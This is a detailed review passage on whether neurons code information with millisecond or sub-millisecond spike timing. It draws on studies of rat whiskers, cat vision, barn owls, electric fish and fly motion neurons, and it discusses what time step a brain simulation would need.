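All the information about the whisker arrives within 30 to 40 ms, a period that Panzeri and colleagues call the encoding window. The encoding timescale is 5 ms, so a receiver would have to tell apart six to eight moments within the window. A neuron typically fires at most once in this time, and the delay before its first spike depends on which whisker moved.

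*The role of spike timing in the coding of stimulus location* (2001) reports that precise spike times provide 44 per cent more information about the whisker than the total number of spikes, so the count alone would retain about 70 per cent of the information. According to *Reading spike timing without a clock*, which reviews these recordings from anaesthetised rats, the first spike carries almost all the information, and later spikes mostly repeat it.

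The stimulus in these results is the identity of a whisker, which does not change during the 40 ms after the whisker moves. The results count as genuine temporal coding because the spike timing cannot simply follow changes in the stimulus. If a whisker instead vibrated 100 times per second and a neuron fired once per cycle, its spikes would be precisely timed only because the vibration was. In general, Panzeri and colleagues consider coding truly temporal if the encoding window is longer than the encoding timescale, so that the position of a spike within the window matters.

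An experimenter measures the delay of the first spike from the moment she moves the whisker, but the rat's brain has no independent way of knowing when that was. Panzeri and colleagues reply that later brain areas could instead compare the spike times of different neurons. If neurons in one column of cortex fire 5 ms before those in the next, that difference indicates which whisker moved, without reference to when it moved.

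The whisker code is simple, although it uses precise spike times. *Population coding of stimulus location in rat somatosensory cortex* (2001) separates the information in the times of individual spikes from that in patterns, such as a particular interval between two spikes of the same neuron. Individual spike times accounted for 82 to 85 per cent of the total information. Neurons in the same column also carried overlapping information, so a receiver could average over them. A firing rate calculated over a group of similar neurons, and allowed to change every 5 ms, would preserve most of this code. In this case the rate view and the millisecond view differ more over how quickly the signal changes than over what the signal is.

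Neurons also encode touch at this fine timescale in awake animals, so it is not an effect of anaesthesia. In *Short Time-Scale Sensory Coding in S1 during Discrimination of Whisker Vibrotactile Sequences*, McGuire, Telian and colleagues (2016) trained rats to distinguish sequences of taps on a whisker. The taps differed in their individual movements, which lasted 5 to 20 ms, and in their average speed over 150 ms. About half the neurons recorded in the touch area, and nearly three-quarters of those in its middle and upper layers, encoded the sequences at 20 ms or finer, mostly at 5 to 10 ms. The rats appeared to rely on the average speed, so neurons can encode finer timing than behaviour uses.

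### Natural scenes in the thalamus and visual cortex

Vision has longer encoding timescales than touch, but visual neurons still respond with more precise timing than that of the changes in the scenes they respond to. Butts and colleagues recorded from neurons in the visual part of a cat's thalamus while showing the cat either a rapidly flickering screen or a film from a camera mounted on the head of a roaming cat. Each neuron responds only to certain changes in a small part of the scene, so they calculated how closely the scene matched the neuron's preferred stimulus at each moment. They then compared how long each match lasted with how long the neuron's response lasted.

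Butts and colleagues found that responses to both the flicker and the film lasted about a third as long as the matches that triggered them, even though the film changed more slowly and the spikes it evoked had two to four times as much jitter. The precision of these neurons therefore depends on how fast the stimulus changes, so no fixed number of milliseconds describes it.

Slow scenes need spikes this precise because jitter blurs the fastest parts of a signal first. Suppose someone reconstructs the scene from the spikes. The coherence measures how closely the reconstruction follows the scene at each frequency $f$, from 0 for no relationship to 1 for a perfect one. Butts and colleagues show that jitter $\sigma_t$ multiplies the coherence by

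$$e^{-(2\pi f\sigma_t)^2}.$$

During the film, the neurons responded mainly to changes at 5 to 20 cycles per second. At 20 cycles per second, 10 ms of jitter leaves 21 per cent of the coherence, while 3 ms leaves 87 per cent. Spikes must therefore be accurate to a few milliseconds to follow a change whose cycle lasts 50 ms.

Outside an experiment, a cat never sees exactly the same scene twice, so its cortex cannot compare a neuron's spikes across repetitions. The cortex receives spikes from many thalamic neurons during a single viewing, and can use only their timing relative to one another. Desbordes, Jin and colleagues (2008), in *Timing Precision in Population Coding of Natural Scenes*, measured this relative timing by recording from several thalamic neurons at once in anaesthetised cats. When they reduced the film's contrast by 63 per cent, the jitter of a neuron's response across repetitions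 rose from 8.2 to 10.9 ms, but the precision of the relative timing of two neurons' spikes within a single showing barely changed and stayed on the order of 10 ms. The information that reaches the cortex may therefore be more stable than the responses of any one neuron suggest.

Neurons in the primary visual cortex are somewhat less precise. In *Animation of natural scene by virtual eye-movements evokes high precision*, Baudot, Levy and colleagues (2013) recorded the membrane voltage of single neurons in anaesthetised cats. For each neuron, they showed the cat a moving striped pattern, dense visual noise, and a photograph shifted across the screen as if the cat were moving its eyes. They also showed a striped pattern that moved in the same way as the photograph. In most neurons, only the moving photograph produced sparse spikes that recurred on each trial with a precision of 10 to 20 ms.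 The voltage also followed nearly the same irregular course each time, even during periods of several hundred milliseconds without spikes.

Baudot and colleagues attribute the precision to the timing of excitation and inhibition. Under natural stimulation, excitation outweighs inhibition only briefly, and the neuron fires during those moments. In Shadlen and Newsome's model, the balance between excitation and inhibition makes a neuron lose the timing of its inputs. The cat recordings suggest that the same balance can make spikes more precise if it shifts abruptly. The same neurons also became much more reliable when the stimulus resembled what an animal normally sees, so the variable responses to simple stimuli that supported the rate view may not generalise far.

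### Does the timing merely follow the stimulus?

A defender of the rate view can object that precise spikes prove little if they only track a changing stimulus. If a light flickers quickly and a neuron's firing rate rises with each flash, spike counts in narrow bins will carry more information than counts in wide bins, which average over several flashes. The neuron is still using a firing rate, but one that changes quickly.

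The measured timescale of a neuron's response can reflect the experimenter's choice of stimulus. *Push-Pull Receptive Field Organization and Synaptic Depression* reports that thalamic neurons responded with a timescale of about 82 ms to a striped pattern that drifted past twice per second. The speed of the pattern roughly set this timescale, and the same kind of neuron fires far more precisely when the scene changes quickly.

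The objection does not apply to the whisker experiments, where the stimulus feature stays constant while the spike times vary. It is partly right for the thalamus, where spikes do mark moments in the changing scene. But if a neuron's firing rate simply followed the match between the scene and its preferred stimulus, its responses would last about three times as long as real ones do, so the neuron also sharpens the timing of the stimulus. Butts and colleagues think a suppressive process, probably in the retina, cuts the response off soon after it begins.

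The objection makes little difference to the time step needed, because a simulation has to follow a rapidly changing firing rate as closely as it would a true timing code.

### What the millisecond view implies for the time step

For much of sensory cortex, the evidence supports a time step of about 1 ms. The shortest encoding timescale in the touch area is 2 ms. Two spikes that far apart would fall into the same 5 ms step 60 per cent of the time, and the simulation would lose their order, but they would always fall into different 1 ms steps. Rounding each spike to the nearest millisecond adds an error with a standard deviation of 0.29 ms, which would raise a natural jitter of 1 ms to only about 1.04 ms. A 0.1 ms step would therefore do little to improve the simulation of cortical encoding, although the numerical method may still require one.

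If responses in visual cortex are precise only to 10 or 20 ms, a simulation could use a time step of several milliseconds there. A program with one time step for the whole brain would have to use the shortest step that any area needs, but a program that allowed different steps could update visual areas less often than touch areas. The computation saved would also depend on the stimuli, since faster-changing scenes produce more precise spikes.

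The encoding timescales in the table come only from primary sensory areas. Much less is known about association cortex, which combines information from several senses, guides decisions, and makes up a large part of the human cortex. Some evidence suggests that association areas work slowly. In mice judging sounds, information about the stimulus stayed in the same form for much longer in the posterior parietal cortex, an association area, than in auditory cortex, and it lasted longer when the mice chose correctly.

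Panzeri and colleagues stress that information can remain stable for seconds even if neurons encode it with fine timing at every moment. For instance, a group of neurons might repeat the same precisely timed sequence of spikes throughout a decision. The persistence of a signal therefore does not show that a coarse time step is enough to simulate it. A modeller who chose a 10 ms step for association cortex would need measurements of its encoding timescale.

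## The case that some neurons compute at sub-millisecond resolution

Some animals act on time differences far shorter than a spike. A barn owl can distinguish sounds whose arrival times at its two ears differ by about 10 microseconds (µs), a hundredth of a millisecond, and some electric fish detect differences of less than 1 µs. Cariani and Baker argue in *Survey of temporal coding of sensory information* (2025) that timing codes exist in nearly every sense, often with millisecond or sub-millisecond resolution. If neurons throughout the brain computed at this resolution, a 1 ms time step would be too coarse to simulate them.

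### How a barn owl locates a sound

A sound from the right reaches the right ear slightly before the left. In humans this interaural time difference is at most about 500 µs. People can detect changes of 10 to 20 µs, which correspond to one or two degrees of direction. Barn owls use interaural time differences to catch prey in almost total darkness.

Lloyd Jeffress proposed the classic explanation in 1948. It starts with phase locking, the tendency of neurons in the pathway from each ear to fire at a particular point in the cycle of a sound wave. A neuron may skip many cycles, but when it fires, it does so at roughly the same point. Cariani and Baker report that phase locking works up to about 10,000 cycles per second in barn owls, where a cycle lasts only 100 µs. In mammals the limit is between 3,000 and 8,000 cycles per second.

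Axons from both ears run to a row of neurons in the brainstem. The axons differ in length, so each neuron receives the two ears' spikes with a different relative delay, and it fires most when they arrive together. A sound from straight ahead would most excite a neuron whose two paths are equal. A sound that reaches the right ear 100 µs before the left would most excite the neuron whose path from the right ear takes 100 µs longer, because the spikes from both ears would then arrive together. If spikes travel at 1 metre per second, that delay requires an extra 0.1 mm of axon.

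The position of the most active neuron therefore indicates the sound's direction, an arrangement known as a place code. Later brain areas can read the direction from firing rates and need no microsecond timing of their own. In mathematical terms, the row of neurons approximates a cross-correlation. If $x_L(t)$ and $x_R(t)$ are the signals from the left and right ears, and $\delta$ is the extra delay on a neuron's right-hand path, its firing rate increases with

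$$C(\delta) = \int x_L(t)\,x_R(t-\delta)\,dt,$$

which is largest when $\delta$ equals the time by which the right ear leads.

Birds fit this model well. *Cellular Strategies for Frequency-Dependent Computation of Interaural Time Difference* (Yamada and Kuba, 2022) describes such a circuit in chickens, where the axons from the opposite ear provide the graded delays. *Neural timing of stimulus events with microsecond precision* (Luo, Macias and colleagues, 2018) reports that in the barn owl's midbrain, a later stage of processing, many single neurons change their firing rate in response to time differences smaller than the owl can detect.

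Mammals compare the timing of sound at the two ears in a brainstem nucleus called the medial superior olive, and they too can detect differences of 10 µs. Their anatomy matches Jeffress's model less closely. Neurons in this nucleus also receive inhibition from both ears, precisely timed to the sound, which may shift the time difference at which each neuron fires most. Delays along axons may be only part of the mechanism. Yamada and Kuba note, however, that researchers still disagree about what the inhibition does.

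### What makes these neurons fast

Shadlen and Newsome rejected coincidence detection in the cortex because cortical membranes are too slow for it. In the medial superior olive, the membrane time constant is only 0.3 to 0.5 ms, as Keine and Englitz (2025) report in *Cellular and synaptic specializations for sub-millisecond precision in the mammalian auditory brainstem*. With a time constant of 0.4 ms, only 8 per cent of a voltage change remains after 1 ms, compared with 90 per cent for a time constant of 10 ms, which is typical elsewhere. At 10 ms, inputs a millisecond apart therefore still add up almost fully.

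These neurons have a short time constant because their membrane resistance is very low. Many of their potassium channels are open at rest, as are HCN channels, so charge leaks out quickly. Each input opens more potassium channels, which cut the voltage rise short. *Distinct Distribution Patterns of Potassium Channel Sub-Units in Somato-Dendritic Compartments of Neurons* (Nabel, Callan et al., 2019) attributes the neurons' timing sensitivity of tens of microseconds to these two kinds of channel.

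A given current changes the voltage of a leaky membrane less, so the inputs must be strong as well as brief. The receptors at these synapses keep the current brief by opening and closing quickly. Earlier in the pathway, some axons end in giant synapses that wrap around the next cell's soma. In cats, one such synapse has 500 to 2,000 sites that can release neurotransmitter, enough to pass on the timing of a spike reliably.

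Even a time constant of 0.4 ms is 40 times longer than 10 µs. If two equal inputs arrive 10 µs apart instead of together, their combined peak voltage falls by only about 1 per cent. This makes the neuron slightly less likely to fire, but a single spike is not enough to detect the change, so the owl's precision must come from many spikes.

### Electric fish

Weakly electric fish generate an electric field that alternates a few hundred times per second, and sense nearby objects by how they distort it. When a neighbour's field has almost the same frequency, the two fields interfere, so the fish shifts its own frequency away from the neighbour's. To shift in the right direction, it compares the timing of the electric signal at different parts of its skin.

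*A time-comparison circuit in the electric fish midbrain. I. Behavior and physiology* (Carr, Heiligenberg and Rose, 1986) reports that the South American fish *Eigenmannia* detects timing differences as small as 0.4 µs. The neurons that carry this timing each fire once per cycle of the electric signal. Their spikes had an average jitter of 30 µs in nerve fibres from the skin and 11 µs in midbrain neurons, which combine signals from many fibres. The fish's behaviour was therefore much more precise than the neurons in this pathway.

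Other single neurons come much closer to the precision of behaviour. Matsushita and Kawasaki (2005), in *Neuronal Sensitivity to Microsecond Time Disparities in the Electrosensory System of Gymnarchus*, studied an African fish that evolved the same ability independently. They placed the fish's head and trunk in separate compartments, applied an alternating voltage to each, and varied the relative timing of the two twice per second. Of 123 hindbrain neurons, 60 per cent changed their firing rate when the timing shifted by 5 µs. Three responded to a shift of 0.5 µs, which is about the smallest that the fish itself responds to.

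However, these neurons needed several seconds of signal to respond to time differences at their thresholds. The spikes that reach them have a jitter of 5.6 µs. An input fibre firing 400 spikes per second delivers 800 spikes in two seconds, and if their timing errors are independent, the average error has a standard deviation of $5.6/\sqrt{800} \approx 0.2$ µs. A single neuron can therefore respond to time differences much smaller than the jitter of its inputs if it averages over time.

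### Averaging over many neurons

An animal that has to react quickly can average over neurons instead. If $n$ neurons respond to the same event with independent timing errors of standard deviation $\sigma$, their average response time has a standard deviation of

$$\sigma_n = \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{n}}.$$

Averaging the spike times of a thousand neurons, each with 100 µs of independent jitter, would reduce the jitter to 3.2 µs. As with firing rates, errors that the neurons share do not average out.

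Big brown bats judge distance by the delay of an echo and can tell apart delays that differ by 36 to 80 µs. Luo and colleagues recorded from the midbrain of awake bats listening to artificial calls. With 3 ms calls, the most precise single neuron had a jitter of 140 µs, and the median neuron 1.36 ms. They also recorded the combined electrical signal of many neurons firing together, which had a jitter as low as 53 µs with 3 ms calls and 17 µs with 1 ms calls.

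The improvement depends on synchrony. In the simulations, 50 neurons that all fired within 1 ms produced a combined signal about four times as precise as a single neuron, somewhat less than the factor of seven that the formula predicts. When the spikes were spread over 10 ms, adding more neurons hardly improved the precision. An electrode measures this combined signal, so it is unclear whether the bat's brain extracts the same timing.

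A simulation can sometimes reproduce behaviour with microsecond precision using a time step much longer than a microsecond. Suppose a thousand neurons respond to a click with 1 ms of independent jitter, and a simulation rounds each spike to the nearest millisecond. Some spikes move forward and others back, so the rounding errors largely cancel, and the error in the average response time rises only from 32 to 33 µs. If the neurons had only 0.05 ms of jitter, nearly all their spikes would usually round to the same millisecond, and the average could be wrong by almost half a millisecond. A coarse step therefore causes the largest errors when individual neurons are precise, as they are in the auditory brainstem.

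### The fly's motion-sensitive neuron

Sound waves and electric fields change quickly, so precise spikes in the owl and the fish may simply follow the stimulus. Fly vision is a stronger test. The neuron H1 responds to horizontal motion across a fly's field of view. Flies have only a small group of such neurons, which help them fly straight.

Nemenman, Lewen and colleagues (2008), in *Neural Coding of Natural Stimuli*, recorded from H1 outdoors, in the kind of surroundings where they had caught the flies. They fixed a fly to a motor that rotated it much as a fly turns in free flight, but at half the speed. The rotation had almost no components faster than 30 cycles per second, and its speed stayed correlated over about 55 ms. Yet when they repeated the same motion 100 times, the timing of some spikes varied by only 0.7 ms, and the length of some intervals between spikes by only 0.2 ms.

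To measure how much information this precision carries, they calculated the mutual information as a difference between two entropies,

$$I = S_{\text{total}} - S_{\text{noise}},$$

Entropy here measures how varied the responses are, either across all motions ($S_{\text{total}}$) or across repetitions of one motion ($S_{\text{noise}}$). Narrow bins again allow far more spike patterns than an experiment can sample.

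Nemenman and colleagues dealt with this by measuring how often spike patterns recur. In a group of 23 people, two probably share a birthday, although there are 365 possible dates. Someone who didn't know the length of the year could estimate it from the number of shared birthdays in a small group. Repeated spike patterns in a small sample similarly indicate how many patterns a neuron commonly produces. The method also starts by assuming that all values of the entropy are equally likely, because other seemingly neutral assumptions bias the estimate.

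The information rate doubled as the bins narrowed from 25 ms to less than 1 ms. Part of the gain came from narrowing them from 2 ms to 0.5 ms or less, but the paper gives two different figures for this part. In one passage, the finer bins provide nearly 30 per cent more information than 2 ms bins. In another, this last stage accounts for about 30 per cent of the total increase, which would be only about 18 per cent more information than at 2 ms. The gain from timing below 1 ms is smaller than either figure.

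The extra information describes the motion. Nemenman and colleagues compared pairs of spikes that look identical in 2 ms bins and found that different intervals between the spikes corresponded to differently shaped movements. When the interval was the same but both spikes came slightly later, the fly's change of direction also came later.

Relative to its stimulus, H1 is much more precise than the neurons in the cat's thalamus. Its spike times are precise to less than a millisecond, while the fastest cycles in the motion they describe last over 30 ms. The experiment shows how finely H1 encodes motion, but the fly's flight muscles may use a coarser version of the signal.

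### Self-motion in monkeys

The vestibular system, which senses head movements through organs in the inner ear, is sometimes grouped with these cases because its spikes are precise. In *Self-motion evokes precise spike timing in the primate vestibular system*, Jamali, Chacron and Cullen (2016) rotated macaques irregularly at up to 20 cycles per second and recorded from 57 nerve fibres and 24 of the brainstem neurons that receive such signals. They then tried to identify which of 20 one-second movements had produced a given spike train, varying how finely they compared spike times.

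Comparing spikes at a timescale of about 6 ms worked best for the brainstem neurons and for fibres that fire irregularly at rest, while about 30 ms worked best for fibres that fire regularly at rest. In the irregular fibres, 1 ms worked less well than 6 ms, so these results support a timing code at the scale of several milliseconds. Jamali and colleagues explained the results with a model neuron simulated at a time step of 0.025 ms, but the time step of a simulation does not show how precise the neural code is.

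The fibres that fired irregularly at rest responded more precisely to movement. They are noisier but also more sensitive to motion. When Jamali and colleagues increased both noise and sensitivity in their model, the spike times distinguished movements better. This is further evidence that irregular firing does not mean only the firing rate matters.

### How far the cases generalise

The clearest sub-millisecond codes are in sense organs, the brainstem, the midbrain and insects. Panzeri and colleagues collected encoding timescales from the cortex, and none was shorter than a millisecond. Keine and Englitz suggest this is because the brain cannot preserve microsecond timing for long, so circuits have to use it within a few synapses of the ear. After that, firing rates can carry the result.

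Auditory cortex comes closest to an exception. Cariani and Baker report that the first spike after a sound begins can be about as precise there as in the auditory nerve, with a jitter of a fraction of a millisecond. They think neurons between the nerve and the cortex preserve this precision by responding to coincidences among many inputs. This is evidence that the spikes are precise, but the encoding timescale in auditory cortex is 5 to 10 ms. Cortical neurons also follow repeating sounds only up to a few hundred cycles per second, far below the limit in the auditory nerve. Fast spikes in dendrites might let cortical neurons detect finer coincidences than expected from their membranes, but no cortical circuit is known to compare times to within 10 µs as the medial superior olive does.

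The specialised circuits are probably also a tiny part of the human brain, though their exact share is uncertain. Even a million neurons would be only about 0.001 per cent of the brain's roughly 86 billion. Compared with updating every neuron every 1 ms, updating those million every 0.01 ms would add only about 0.1 per cent to the number of neuron updates, while updating the whole brain every 0.01 ms would multiply it by 100.

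### Replacing the circuit with a direct calculation

A program may not need to simulate the spikes of a sound-localisation circuit at all. If later areas use only the sound's direction, it could cross-correlate the two ears' signals and pass on the result as firing rates. Suppose it divides the sound into 100 frequency bands, samples each 50,000 times per second, and compares the ears at 51 delays between −500 and +500 µs. With one multiplication and one addition per comparison, the cost is

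$$100 \times 50{,}000 \times 51 \times 2 \approx 5 \times 10^{8} \text{ FLOP/s},$$

about one two-millionth of Carlsmith's $10^{15}$. The delays are 20 µs apart, but the program can estimate finer differences by interpolating between them.

This calculation still needs finely sampled sound, but the rest of the simulation can use a longer step. The program could also store the time difference as a phase and update it every few milliseconds while the sound source moves. At 1,000 cycles per second, a difference of 10 µs is a hundredth of a cycle, or 3.6 degrees.

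A simple cross-correlation cannot fully replace the biological circuit. Inhibition and the shape of the dendrites keep the neurons sensitive to time differences whether a sound is quiet or loud, and a replacement would have to reproduce any of these effects that later brain areas depend on. A scientist studying how the circuit works would still have to simulate its spikes.

Modellers can use the shortcut because researchers know what the circuit computes. For H1, researchers know that fine spike timing carries information about motion, but not how much of it the fly uses. A modeller could replace H1 with a direct calculation of the fly's rotation, but she could not be sure the replacement was adequate without knowing which information later neurons use.

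## Does the cortex preserve and use precise spike timing?

Cortical neurons can fire with millisecond precision, and in the touch area their spike times carry information about the stimulus. The brain can compute with that information only if the timing survives in a network where each neuron receives thousands of noisy inputs, and only if later areas respond to it. Defenders of the rate view doubt that either condition is met.

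### One extra spike in a living rat

*Sensitivity to perturbations in vivo implies high noise* (London, Roth and colleagues, 2010) examined how a single extra spike changes activity in a living cortex. Small random differences grow if an extra spike causes more than one further spike on average, and die out if it causes fewer than one. If they grow, two presentations of the same stimulus soon produce different spike patterns.

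The number of further spikes is the number of neurons that a cell connects to, multiplied by the probability that one input makes the receiving neuron fire an extra spike. Anatomical studies put the number of connections between 1,000 and 2,000. To measure the probability, London and colleagues recorded from 40 neurons in the whisker area of anaesthetised rats and injected brief pulses of current that imitated synaptic inputs. A single pulse had no visible effect, but over many repetitions the neurons fired slightly more often in the 5 ms after a pulse. The probability of an extra spike rose by 0.061 per picocoulomb (pC) of charge, and published recordings suggest that a typical excitatory input delivers 0.31 pC. Together these figures give

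$$0.061 \times 0.31 \approx 0.019, \qquad 1{,}500 \times 0.019 \approx 28.$$

One extra spike therefore causes about 28 more, give or take 13. If each of those caused another 28, there would be about 17 million extra spikes after five rounds. In practice the growth slows because extra spikes from excitatory and inhibitory neurons increasingly reach the same cells, where their effects cancel.

The figure of 28 is calculated, because nobody can record from all the neurons that one cell contacts, but London and colleagues could test a prediction that follows from it. Only about 4 per cent of nearby neurons in this area receive a connection from a given cell, so one spike should cause 0.04 × 0.019 ≈ 0.0008 extra spikes in an average neighbour. Spread over 10 to 20 ms, that would raise the neighbour's firing rate by 0.04 to 0.08 spikes per second. They used about 13,000 current pulses to trigger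 single spikes in ten neurons, and recorded the surrounding cells with a 16-contact probe. The measured rate rose by 0.03 to 0.065 spikes per second.

Some of the effect is inhibitory. ECN Berlin describes recordings from James Poulet's laboratory in which a single spike from an excitatory cell triggered no spikes in the other excitatory cells it contacted. Instead, it made one type of inhibitory neuron fire, which kept that neuron's own targets, including excitatory cells, from firing. The two results may not conflict, because a 2 per cent chance of an extra spike would be easy to miss in a small sample. Suppressed spikes also disturb the pattern of activity, as extra spikes do.

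### From extra spikes to voltage noise

London and colleagues then estimated how much noise this amplification creates. Imagine two trials that were identical until one random event. Once the differences have stopped growing, suppose that $m$ of a neuron's $K$ inputs differ between the trials within the time over which the neuron adds them up. The probability that any one input differs is $m/K$. Some of the differences are extra spikes and others are missing ones, so their combined effect grows only with $\sqrt{m}$. If a single input changes the neuron's output with probability $p$, the neuron's own output differs with probability $\sqrt{m}\,p$. Every neuron is also an input to others, so the two probabilities must match:

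$$\frac{m}{K} = \sqrt{m}\,p \quad\Rightarrow\quad \sqrt{m} = Kp.$$

If each input changes the voltage by $V$, the difference in voltage between the trials is proportional to $\sqrt{m}\,V = KpV$, where $Kp$ is 28 and $V$ is about 1 mV. In a fuller analysis that allows for correlated inputs and for the limit on how many spikes can differ, the constant of proportionality is between 0.08 and 0.16, so the noise is 2.2 to 4.5 mV. Mainen and Sejnowski found at most 0.5 mV of noise in slices with blocked synapses.

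For a neuron to fire with 1 ms precision despite this noise, its voltage would have to rise by about twice the noise, or 4.4 to 9 mV, within 1 ms. London and colleagues searched recordings from nine neurons and found jumps this steep about once every three hours per neuron. Jumps steep enough for 5 ms precision occurred less than once every 100 seconds, and those steep enough for 10 to 20 ms precision less than once every 40 seconds. Neurons in this area fire roughly once per second, so very few of their spikes could have been precise.

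### Does sensitivity imply a rate code?

London and colleagues conclude that when a single spike can change the activity of the whole network, individual spikes do not carry meaning. A network's activity has limits, so if some differences grow, others must shrink, and the network quickly loses information about its past. An extra spike changes the later pattern completely, but nobody could work out from that pattern which spike had been added. A brain with such a network needs a code that random changes do not disrupt, such as the average firing rate of a large population.

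The measurement of amplification is the most certain part of this argument. The count of steep voltage jumps is less certain, because such jumps may be more common in awake animals. London and colleagues also assumed that a neuron simply adds up its inputs. But in brain slices, well-timed inputs to one dendritic branch can trigger a precise output spike without a large voltage change at the soma beforehand, though it's unclear how often this happens in a living brain.

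They also limit their conclusion to slowly changing stimuli and to later stages of processing. They accept that cortical neurons fire with millisecond precision when a rapidly changing stimulus sends a wave of activity through the cortex. The whisker experiments that support the millisecond view studied this situation, so the two sides disagree less about the data than about how much of the cortex's work depends on such waves.

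### Chaos in simulated cortex

A simulation can repeat a trial exactly except for one spike. In *Large-scale model of mammalian thalamocortical systems*, Izhikevich and Edelman (2008) built a network of a million neurons and almost half a billion synapses, with long-range connections taken from a scan of a human brain. They ran it without noise or outside input, then restarted it from the same state with one extra spike in a single neuron of the frontal cortex. The two runs looked alike at first, but the extra spike caused other spikes to appear or disappear, and eventually the activity of every neuron changed. On average, it took 400 ms for the overall electrical activity of the two runs to differ by one standard deviation.

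Removing a spike had the same effect, and the type and location of the neuron made no significant difference. A network in which tiny changes grow like this is called chaotic. The model had far fewer neurons and fewer synapses per neuron than a human brain, but larger versions of it diverged faster, so a full-sized one might diverge sooner. Izhikevich and Edelman thought it was unclear how to interpret this sensitivity.

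The network ran in isolation, whereas a working cortex constantly receives signals from the senses. In *Cortical reliability amid noise and chaos*, Nolte, Reimann and colleagues (2019) tested the effect of such signals using the Blue Brain Project's model of a small piece of rat touch cortex, with 31,346 neurons and about 36 million synapses. The model includes random events inside cells, mainly the failure of synapses to release neurotransmitter. At a typical synapse between two large neurons of layer 5, one of the cortex's six layers, about 50 per cent of spikes cause a release in a brain slice, but only an estimated 10 per cent do in a living brain.

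Nolte and colleagues saved the complete state of the model and restarted it twice with different random numbers. Without sensory input, the voltage differences between the two runs reached more than half their final size within 20 ms. The runs also diverged, though more slowly, when the researchers removed all randomness and added one spike. Even a current pulse of 1 picoampere lasting 0.1 ms eventually made the runs diverge, although it changed the spike times of only about 108 neurons and moved most of the affected spikes by less than 0.05 ms.

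They then gave the model input from the thalamus, using spike trains recorded from rats during whisker movements. The input was the same on all 30 trials, but the synapses remained noisy. Thalamic fibres supply only 7 per cent of the connections onto neurons in layer 4, the main input layer, and an even smaller share in the layers below. Even so, a small group of neurons now fired at almost the same times on every trial.

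This reliability required the connections within the cortex. When Nolte and colleagues kept the thalamic input but replaced each neuron's cortical input with a recording of spontaneous activity, only neurons close to the thalamic synapses became more reliable. The same cortical connections that amplify noise therefore also amplify a shared signal. The effect depended on the balance between excitation and inhibition. Weaker excitation made spike times less reliable, while stronger excitation made the neurons fire in all-or-nothing bursts that would carry little information about the stimulus.

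Nolte and colleagues describe the precision as millisecond-scale, but their measure of reliability blurs each spike with a 5 ms filter, so it shows agreement only to within several milliseconds. They also used the same thalamic spikes on every trial, whereas a real thalamus varies, so the reliability they found is an upper limit. The study shows that a noisy cortex can produce reliable spike times, but Nolte and colleagues do not claim that the cortex generally uses them as a code.

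### How both results can be true

A network can be sensitive to a single spike and still respond reliably to a stimulus. Tests of sensitivity measure whether a small difference in the network's past grows, while reliability across trials depends on whether the current input is strong enough to make a neuron fire at a particular moment, whatever happened before.

Nolte and colleagues made both comparisons in the same simulation. They restarted the model from identical states during the thalamic stimulus. The two runs lost the extra similarity that came from their shared starting state about as quickly as they had without a stimulus. They remained as similar as any two trials with the same stimulus, so the network's activity still depended on its input but no longer on its starting state.

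A single neuron's spike jitter equals the noise divided by the slope of the voltage at threshold. With London and colleagues' noise of 2.2 to 4.5 mV, a voltage that drifts upward by 10 mV in 50 ms has a slope of 0.2 mV per millisecond, which gives a jitter of 11 to 22 ms. If many inputs arrive together and raise the voltage by 10 mV in 5 ms, the jitter falls to 1.1 to 2.3 ms. A synchronous volley can therefore produce a precise spike in a noisy network. Between volleys, the neuron's spike times depend on the network's past activity and differ from trial to trial.

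Recordings from active animals fit this account. Hires, Gutnisky and colleagues recorded from mice touching objects with their whiskers in *Low-noise encoding of active touch by layer 4 in the somatosensory cortex* (2015). Excitatory layer 4 neurons fired more than 70 per cent of their spikes in millisecond-scale periods after a touch. The number of spikes per touch varied less than in a Poisson process, often as little as is possible for whole numbers of spikes. However, layer 4 receives signals directly from the thalamus, so precision there doesn't show that timing survives many stages later.

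### Can later areas detect a few milliseconds?

Yang, DeWeese, Otazu and colleagues (2008) tested whether the rest of the brain can detect precise timing in the cortex. In *Millisecond-scale differences in neural activity in auditory cortex can drive decisions*, they used pairs of electrodes implanted in the auditory cortex of rats to create timing differences, and trained the rats to report them. The rats learned to make decisions based on differences as short as 3 ms.

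In these experiments, the rats had to distinguish simultaneous stimulation of two nearby sites from stimulation of one slightly after the other. Panzeri and colleagues report that the shortest delay the rats could detect was 1 ms in the touch area, 3 ms in the auditory area and 15 ms in the visual area. The encoding timescales of these areas follow the same order, so each area's output seems to be readable at roughly the precision with which that area encodes its stimuli.

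These delays are the limits of what trained rats can detect, and the animals may not use such fine differences in ordinary perception. An electrode also activates many neurons at once, creating an unusually strong and synchronous signal. The comparison may take place in the stimulated area itself. If activity at the first site changes how neurons at the second site respond 3 ms later, the delay alters which neurons fire and how often. Later areas could then detect the difference from firing rates.

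Bagur, Bourg and colleagues (2025), in *A spatial code for temporal information is necessary for efficient sensory learning*, tried to exclude this kind of conversion. They used mice whose cortical neurons fire in response to light, and shone light on two spots of the auditory cortex, A and B, for 250 ms each. The mice had to distinguish A followed by B from B followed by A. Both sequences produced nearly the same average firing rate in each neuron, so only the order differed. After 2,500 trials none of the seven mice had learned the task, and even with further training only two got slightly above chance, at about 60 per cent. When they had to distinguish A alone from B alone, the mice reached 70 per cent accuracy after about 700 trials on average.

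The mice also failed to distinguish stimulation 15 times per second from 4 times per second when the average firing rates were nearly equal. Bagur and colleagues think the brain must convert the timing of a sound into a pattern of which neurons fire before it can easily learn what the sound means. They found this conversion in the auditory cortex, where many neurons responded differently to a sound and its time-reversed version.

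The mouse experiment used intervals of hundreds of milliseconds, so it does not refute the rat results. The two results are consistent if neurons can directly compare inputs a few milliseconds apart, because the inputs' effects overlap, but need a separate mechanism to compare inputs 250 ms apart. If so, much of the brain may use fine timing locally and pass on the result as a firing rate.

### Do precise spikes go with correct choices?

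To estimate the readout timescale when an animal perceives a real object, researchers use intersection information, the part of the stimulus information in the spikes that affects the animal's choice. Artificial stimulation cannot show what the animal uses in this case.

Suppose a rat judges which of two textures it is touching and is right on 82 of 100 trials. An experimenter tries to identify the texture on each trial from the rat's spikes, once using their timing and once using their number. Each method succeeds on 80 trials, but not the same 80.

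| Spike feature | Rat correct when the feature indicates the right texture | Rat correct when it indicates the wrong one |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | 72 of 80 trials (90%) | 10 of 20 trials (50%) |
| Count | 66 of 80 trials (82.5%) | 16 of 20 trials (80%) |

Spike timing and spike count indicate the texture equally accurately, but only timing predicts the rat's choices. One simple measure of intersection information is the share of trials on which the spikes indicate the correct texture and the rat also chooses correctly. This share is 72 per cent for timing and 66 per cent for count. If the spikes and choices were unrelated, it would be the product of their separate accuracies, 0.80 × 0.82, or about 66 per cent, so the count has no real link to the choice.

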